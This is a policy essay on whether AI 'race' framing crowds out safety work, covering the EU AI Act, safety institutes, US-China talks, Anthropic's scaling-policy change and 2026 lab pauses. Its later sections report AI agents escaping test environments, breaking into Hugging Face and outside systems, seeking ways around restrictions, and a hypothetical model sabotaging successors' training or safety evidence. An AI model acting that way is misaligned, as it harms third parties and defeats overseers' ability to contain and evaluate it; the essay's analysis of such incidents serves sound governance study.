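The Act is Europe's strictest AI law, but it exempts AI developed or used only for military, defence or national security purposes, including the systems whose mistakes may be deadliest. An army can buy software that spots tanks in drone video without the supplier meeting any of the Act's requirements. If the supplier adapts the software for a city police force, the Act applies. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so European legislators had limited room to regulate these uses.

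Fear of falling behind has also weakened the EU's civilian AI rules, although Europeans usually talk more of catching up with America and China than of beating them. In late 2023, when the AI Act was almost finished, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the largest models. France and Germany had promising developers in Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The rules survived in a lighter form. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. That November it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, some until as late as December 2027 and others until August 2028.

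Officials had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. But the Commission also presented the change as part of making Europe more competitive. The delay would mainly hurt people such as job applicants, since the proposal left the duties on frontier models unchanged and gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. Britain made a similar choice when it kept testing AI models for weapons risks but dropped its work on bias.

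### Smaller institutes in Asia

The governments that agreed in Seoul in 2024 to cooperate on AI safety let each country decide what its own institute should do, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out. Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, publishes guides to testing AI and advises ministries and companies, but it can't order developers to do anything.

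South Korea opened its institute that November inside a government-funded electronics laboratory. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis and requires safety measures for the largest models. A ministry enforces the law, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is very small for a large AI company. In January 2025, India announced an institute that spreads research among universities and other partners, which are to build tools suited to Indian languages and conditions and have no power over companies.

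### The network that stopped saying "safety"

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India did not join. In the network's *Mission statement* (2024), the members promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

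A year later, at a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025) noted in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that the American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The Trump administration presumably found a name about measurement easier to accept, and the United States stayed in the network.

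The network's work is technical enough to suit either name. For example, if two institutes test the same model's hacking ability, but one gives it ten minutes and the other gives it a day and better tools, they may report opposite results. The network finished its first guidance on such problems in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under that guidance, testers should decide what they want to find out, make their settings comparable, try hard to draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs.

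Canada's institute added an essay arguing that testers should share as much as they safely can, explaining their aims and methods but withholding, for example, test questions about making nerve agents. That advice is at odds with Washington's decision in June to pause public reports from its testing office. France's institute suggested that testers with little time should first ask which decision a result could change. That question is awkward for the American and British institutes, because neither can stop a release, whatever a test finds.

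### Do the three powers mean the same thing by safety?

One explanation for the slow progress is that governments use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang, whose word counts for "safety" in American, European and Chinese policy appeared earlier, also mapped how the whole vocabulary of each government fits together. They treated each important term as a point in a network and linked terms that tended to occur close together. They scored the closeness of two terms, *x* and *y*, with this formula:

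NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))] / −log P(*x*, *y*)

P(*x*) is the share of short stretches of text, fifteen terms long, that contain *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both.

Guo and Zhang then looked for two kinds of important term. The first kind has links to many other terms, and they take it to show how a government defines the problem. The term with the most links was "high risk" in the European texts (linked to 37% of the other terms), "risk" in the American texts (39%) and *anquan*, the word for safety and security, in the Chinese texts (29%). The second kind has links to terms that are themselves well connected, and they read these as the means by which a government acts. These were certification procedures and the bodies that carry them out for the EU, fields of use such as education, employment and finance for the United States, and generated content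 and its labelling for China.

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a set of risks to manage sector by sector, and China as a flow of information to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability". They think officials can understand one another and still fail to coordinate, because the same word triggers different procedures in each place.

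The European and Chinese results look plausible, since the AI Act is a product law and China's main AI rules concern online content. The American result is fragile. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts, against 154 in the European and 196 in the Chinese. "Finance", supposedly one of the three main channels of American policy, occurs six times. The strongest American association, between "safety" and "robustness", seems to come from a single use of "robustness". In the published counts, that word appears in 15 of the overlapping fifteen-term stretches, which is the number one use produces. The score is high because 14 of those stretches also contain "safety". The European link between "safety" and "health", by comparison, is based on 715 shared stretches.

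Guo and Zhang do not list the documents they used. The most common term in their American sources is "automated system", a phrase typical of civil rights guidance, so the sample may include little on export controls or defence policy. They acknowledge that official texts can differ from what officials do, and that 2023 to 2025 is a short period to study. They also assume from the start that all three powers have securitised AI and ask what came next, so the study is not evidence that securitisation took place. Their claim that the powers can't be competing over a single asset because they define AI differently doesn't follow, since two governments can write very different rules about chatbots and still want the same chips.

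Negotiators should therefore try to agree on something narrower than "safe AI", such as what to do when an AI agent in one country breaks into a network in the other.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi made the clearest commitment so far in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment is one sentence long and doesn't provide for inspections or define control. Without a definition, an officer with four minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation might count as being in control, even if the computer's output determined the decision in practice.

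AI was at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Afterwards the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

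| Point of agreement | How the public knows of it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments' written accounts | What counts as control, and how anyone would check |
| An AI dialogue and an incident channel (September 2026) | An American announcement | Which incidents each side must report, and how soon |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump's remarks | What the guardrails are |
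| AI stays "always under human control" (November 2026) | China's account of the talks | Whether this covers military AI or limits development |
| Humans take part in military decisions made with AI (November 2026) | Bessent's remarks | Which decisions, and whether China describes it the same way |

The incident channel may be the most useful item in the table, because it doesn't require either side to slow down. If an American company's test agent escaped and started copying passwords from a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States. American officials could quickly call to say it was an accident and explain how to shut the agent out. The Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them, since a real attacker would say the same thing. A record of honest reports about smaller incidents would help them decide.

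In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States can want safety cooperation for its own security without trusting China or sharing models with it, because incidents can spread through software and supply chains that both countries use. They admit that a country or company that reports a failure makes everybody else safer but embarrasses itself and may show attackers where it is weak. Neither government will report much if the other uses the reports mainly to score points.

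#### The locks on nuclear weapons

The permissive action links of the Cold War show how rivals can cooperate on safety. President Kennedy ordered these coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, so that a soldier who stole a bomb or a commander who panicked could not set it off without the code. American officials described the idea openly, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt it, but did not share the codes or detailed designs. The locks did not make bombs more powerful, so the Soviet Union could copy the idea without gaining a military advantage, and Americans would be safer if it did. In 1971 the two countries also agreed in writing to maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to notify each other at once of an accident that might cause a nuclear explosion.

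The closest AI equivalent to the lock would be a method for finding out whether a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. An American institute could explain this method to Chinese researchers without giving them a model or the computing power to train one. Some such sharing already happens without a treaty, since the international network has published its testing guidance and Chinese laboratories can read it.

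The comparison with bomb locks fails in several ways. Engineers in 1962 knew how to build a lock that worked, but the British institute says nobody can show that today's safety methods will work on stronger AI. AI agents also looked for ways around their restrictions in the summer of 2026, which a bomb cannot do. And training that makes a model reliably follow safety rules may also make it reliably follow a general's orders, so tests and incident reports are easier to share than training methods, although even a test can help a rival's engineers improve their model.

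Companies also own most of the methods, whereas the American government owned the locks. Washington could describe the locks to Moscow on its own, but it would need Anthropic or OpenAI to cooperate before it could describe their methods. Recipients may also be suspicious. When the United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons after 2001, Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a hidden off switch. A Chinese laboratory would have the same worry about American monitoring software, so it would more readily accept a written procedure that it could turn into its own code.

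#### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham wants a wider agreement. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so it brings in the two governments missing from the testing network. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

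- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

He also offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

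None of the four guardrails requires a country to give up a lead or slow its research, so a government could accept all of them and go on racing. That makes them easier to sign, but much weaker if Burnham is right that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. The demand for independent checks is the most substantial. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh suggested the same arrangement as a way to stop companies from racing in secret. Rival states would find it far harder to accept, because an inspector who can see whether a Chinese model is safe can probably also see how capable it is.

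Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked whether the companies would accept Burnham's proposal, since Anthropic had recently blacked out much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that the proposal had come partly from talking to the companies, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. He could not point to a British law that required any of what he proposed. Byrne's committee had published a list of gaps twelve days earlier, which included prompt incident reports and independent checks, both of which Burnham wants twenty governments to support.

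## Does the race framing crowd out safety work?

Race framing crowds out safety work if a country does less of that work than it would have done over the same period without the framing. Nobody can observe what the country would have done. Suppose a government spends $10 million on testing AI one year and $12 million the next. If it would have spent $20 million in the second year without the framing, the framing reduced spending by $8 million even though the budget grew. If it would have spent only $5 million, the framing added $7 million.

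Commercial competition and security policy are both easy to mistake for race framing. AI companies would compete for customers even if politicians were unaware of foreign rivals such as DeepSeek. A government can also treat AI as a security problem without trying to beat other countries, as Britain mostly does.

### Where the damage should show

Crowding out could work through money, staff, political attention, law, the publication of test results or cooperation abroad.

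| Channel | What crowding out would look like | What has happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Safety budgets stagnate while other AI spending grows | America's testing office gets about $10 million a year, and Britain's gets £66 million | Tight budgets for civilian agencies in general |
| Staff | Testers lose their posts or leave | The White House removed a CAISI director after four days, and the Pentagon halved its independent test office | A quarrel with Anthropic, cost cutting, better pay in industry |
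| Political attention | Leaders talk about China instead of safety | Washington showed little interest until AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, and a great deal afterwards | Accidents, which draw attention under any framing |
| Law | Legislators drop safety bills and give China as the reason | Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, but the Senate refused to block state laws | Companies' wish to avoid costs, a general dislike of regulation |
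| Publication | Officials hide test results to protect a lead | America's testing office stopped publishing most results in 2026, but Britain's carried on | Fear of helping hackers, a wish to control the news |
| Cooperation abroad | Governments refuse joint rules that might help a rival | Washington declined the 2026 text on military AI but opened a dialogue with Beijing | Distrust of international agreements in general |

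The change of president in January 2025 could also explain much of this, though it only partly fits the Pentagon's record. Trump's first administration adopted the department's AI principles, Biden's built on them, and Trump's second put speed first. The rivalry continued under all three administrations and the party in power changed twice, so neither factor alone explains the shift. Hegseth's own priorities probably matter more than either.

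Company profit explains much of the lobbying against AI rules. If companies oppose rules because rules cost money, and mention China because it works, they would find another argument if they couldn't cite China, and the amount of safety law might be about the same. Similarly, a politician who dislikes all regulation hardly needs China as a reason to oppose AI rules. Race framing makes a difference only when it persuades someone whom other arguments would not have.

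The best evidence that the race framing crowds out safety work therefore comes from people who accept that AI is dangerous but give China as their reason for doing less about it. House Speaker Mike Johnson is one example, since he wanted "some safety measures" but rejected a moratorium on the grounds that America would lose the race. Trump is a weaker example. In September he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. But he also thinks fears of AI are overblown (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), so he would have no reason to slow down even without competition from China.

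Governments have both adopted and blocked AI safety rules. In a post about its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act as rules that make frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. All of these came while talk of an AI race was prominent. Publishing a plan takes a developer much less time than the safety tests in SB 1047 would have, which California's governor vetoed, so the race framing may affect how demanding a law is more than whether it passes.

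The race framing does not explain the halt to CAISI's public reports well. Officials were reportedly worried about misuse, not about losing a lead, and the members of Congress who brought up China wanted the reports to resume.

Trump explicitly cited the AI race as his reason for not wanting to govern AI jointly with Xi. Yet he had just agreed with Xi to share information about AI dangers, according to Condon. Sharing a warning about an accident doesn't threaten either country's lead, but a joint rule might. Race framing seems to rule out only the kinds of cooperation that could threaten a country's lead.

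### Britain and America compared

The British and American testing offices are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In the first half of 2025, both dropped "safety" from their names. Both kept their work on hacking and weapons but removed bias and individual rights from their stated tasks. Yet the British office has roughly six to eight times as much money, depending on how one counts the American budget, in an economy about an eighth the size. This suggests that a turn towards security does not necessarily leave safety testing short of money.

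So a security justification is compatible with generous funding, but it is harder to say whether a race justification is. Britain's institute mostly tests other countries' models, so a delay rarely hurts a leading British company. An American official who wants American companies to win has to count every delay as a setback for his own side. The race framing would then explain the gap, as its critics expect.

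The funding gap between the British and American offices could also have other causes. Rishi Sunak made the British institute a personal project, and a British government with a majority can usually fund what it likes, while an American president has to persuade Congress. The quoted budgets also don't show how the gap has changed over time. If it was just as wide before 2025, the American office's new duties did not cause it.

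### What security arguments can pay for

People who want more safety work have good reasons to talk about national security. Some of the work can't be done without the security services. Anthropic quotes a RAND report which found that protecting a company's models from theft by a major foreign intelligence agency is "currently not possible" and will probably need the national security community's help. Classified tests of models' hacking ability also need people with clearances. Senator Ted Budd could ask for CAISI's findings without seeming hostile to American industry, because he could point to the center's warnings about Chinese models.

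Appeals to ethics can lead to binding rules. The EU's AI Act protects job applicants from biased software, covers frontier models and carries large fines, which is more than security arguments have achieved in Washington. But when the EU began to worry about competitiveness, it proposed delaying the rules that protect job applicants and left the duties on frontier models unchanged.

Security money also favours some risks over others, and work on hacking has gained the most. The American executive order of June 2026 is mainly about hacking, and so is much of what companies have done since. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for hacking for the first time. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without anyone guiding each step. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI,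 part II*, the company gave governments detailed proposals for cyber defence and said that its proposals for slowing development would follow "soon".

Biological weapons come second. They are in CAISI's remit and in the September Accord, but the June order leaves them out.

The British and American institutes have both dropped bias as a subject. The AI race framing is not the most likely reason, because Britain dropped it with little talk of a race, and the American commerce secretary's complaint was about "censorship". Neither the June order nor the Accord addresses AI's effect on jobs. Protections against surveillance have fared worse. Anthropic was labelled a supply chain risk over two limits on the use of Claude, one of which was a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. In this case a security argument was used directly against a safeguard, although the Pentagon's reasoning was more about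 dependence on a supplier than about China.

Loss of control doesn't fit easily among the threats security officials handle, because no enemy is behind it. They took notice in the summer of 2026, when it took the familiar form of a hack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treated that incident and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as two signs of the same growing danger.

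People could lose control of an AI model in ways that don't look like a break-in. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one case, in which a model that an AI company uses heavily in its own work interferes with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A government that watches for hacking could easily miss this, because the model attacks no outside network and no customers complain.

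### The promise Anthropic dropped

When Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to pause if its models reached a new level of danger before it had suitable safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the promise covered both development and deployment. Anthropic replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

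Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but that did not prove the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish there are more powerful models.
- Governments had turned towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth", and safety had got little traction at the federal level.
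- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place.

Only the second reason supports the crowding-out claim. The problems with the tests would have weakened the promise even if Anthropic had no rivals. If race framing kept Washington from passing a law that bound every developer, and the lack of a law then made Anthropic unwilling to bind itself, the framing weakened the promise in two steps. That is plausible, but the first step is the uncertain one, for the same reasons that American law is hard to explain.

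People at Anthropic talked to the press about other companies. Semafor reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused and the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the promise because of a race it expected, before that race had forced it to choose whether to pause.

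#### What depends on the rivals

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into a single year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. If one competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

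Anthropic makes no promise for the case in which a rival is close behind and careless, which is what people usually mean by a dangerous race. A single reckless laboratory, whether in China or California, would release Anthropic from its promise to match its competitors. This is roughly what game-theory models predict a leader will do as its lead shrinks, though companies rarely write it down in advance.

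Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded such commitments were worthless. Those judgments are harsh but understandable, since a promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Outsiders can learn more from these reports than from the old promise, but the reports don't halt development.

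### Then companies paused anyway

Five months later a competitor, OpenAI, did pause training. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company was still holding back frontier training and had moved resources to safety.

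OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that on 20 September an agent that was supposed to be looking up information found a gap in its test environment's filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot on the open internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The training already penalised such escapes, and the company abandoned the run for good. On 28 September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to its head of safety systems "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

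Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three in which its models had got out of the test environment and reached real systems. According to 北京商报, the company then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training it considered non-essential. This was a large shift of staff towards safety at a company competing as hard as any.

No law required the pauses, and the president opposed slowing down. The pauses therefore count against the strong version of the claim, that a company in a race has too much to lose by stopping. They count less against the weaker version, that rivalry makes pauses shorter. The September pause ended on 1 October, six days after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI has since said that pausing hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety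 checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants all developers to accept common limits and prove that their safeguards are adequate before going past each one. Nobody outside the company knows how long it would have paused without competitors.

#### The calls for pacing

Support for slowing down had been growing inside the companies. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said laboratories might have to slow down because AI was doing more of the research and monitoring was getting less reliable (Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Dario Amodei's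 essay followed on 12 September, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including access to how it trains models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

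In January Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable because autocracies would carry on. By September, he said, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. If he is describing his reasons accurately, evidence of danger changed his mind even though the rivalry with China continued, which suggests that such evidence can outweigh the race framing.

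The race framing still shapes the case for slowing down. Amodei promises that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he repeats that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is good politics, since it answers Trump's objection in advance, but the lead leaves less room for a slowdown than he suggests. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically powerful would greatly reduce the danger. In May his company put the American lead at "at least several months". A slowdown of a year or two would use up a lead of that size unless China also slowed or tighter chip controls lengthened the lead. He asks for both, but he does not have the power to bring about either.

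#### Whom would a slowdown protect?

According to The AI Daily Brief, critics of the July statement called it virtue signalling and naive about China, and complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. They also suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026) makes the fullest case for that suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that a commercial race to the bottom is real. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public, and argues that every part of the plan helps Anthropic, because the government would make competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

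Karpf's most persuasive argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the state requires it and can impose fines. An evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fifth of what the employees nearby earn will eventually apply for a job there. Having the company's backers pay the evaluator properly would also end the evaluator's independence. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and has already redacted much of one outside evaluator's published evidence.

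A shared speed limit would suit whoever is in front when it starts, because everybody would keep their place, but it could also protect the public. Amodei's November essay moves some way towards Karpf's position by asking for legislation, including audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement. If Congress wrote such a law, the companies would not be policing themselves, though they would certainly try to influence the draft.

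### The figures nobody has put together

Work on the race framing so far consists mostly of models, surveys and close readings of documents. Measuring crowding out would require at least yearly figures for government spending on AI safety, which none of the studies described here tracks. The figures would have to start before 2017, when Americans began worrying about a Chinese lead. They would also have to separate safety testing from the rest of the AI budget, and hacking tests from work on bias, so that a rise in one could not hide a fall in the other.

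Comparing several countries would help more than another close study of the United States. Japan, South Korea, Canada and France all have AI safety institutes, and their governments differ in how much they talk about winning the AI race. If researchers compare only Britain and America, any other difference between the two countries could explain a difference in their safety work. A broader comparison would need a common definition of safety work, and the budgets of institutes that sit inside larger laboratories may be hard to separate out.

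If companies published the share of their staff and computing power they give to safety each year, researchers could see whether it fell when a rival released a better model. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he gives no number.
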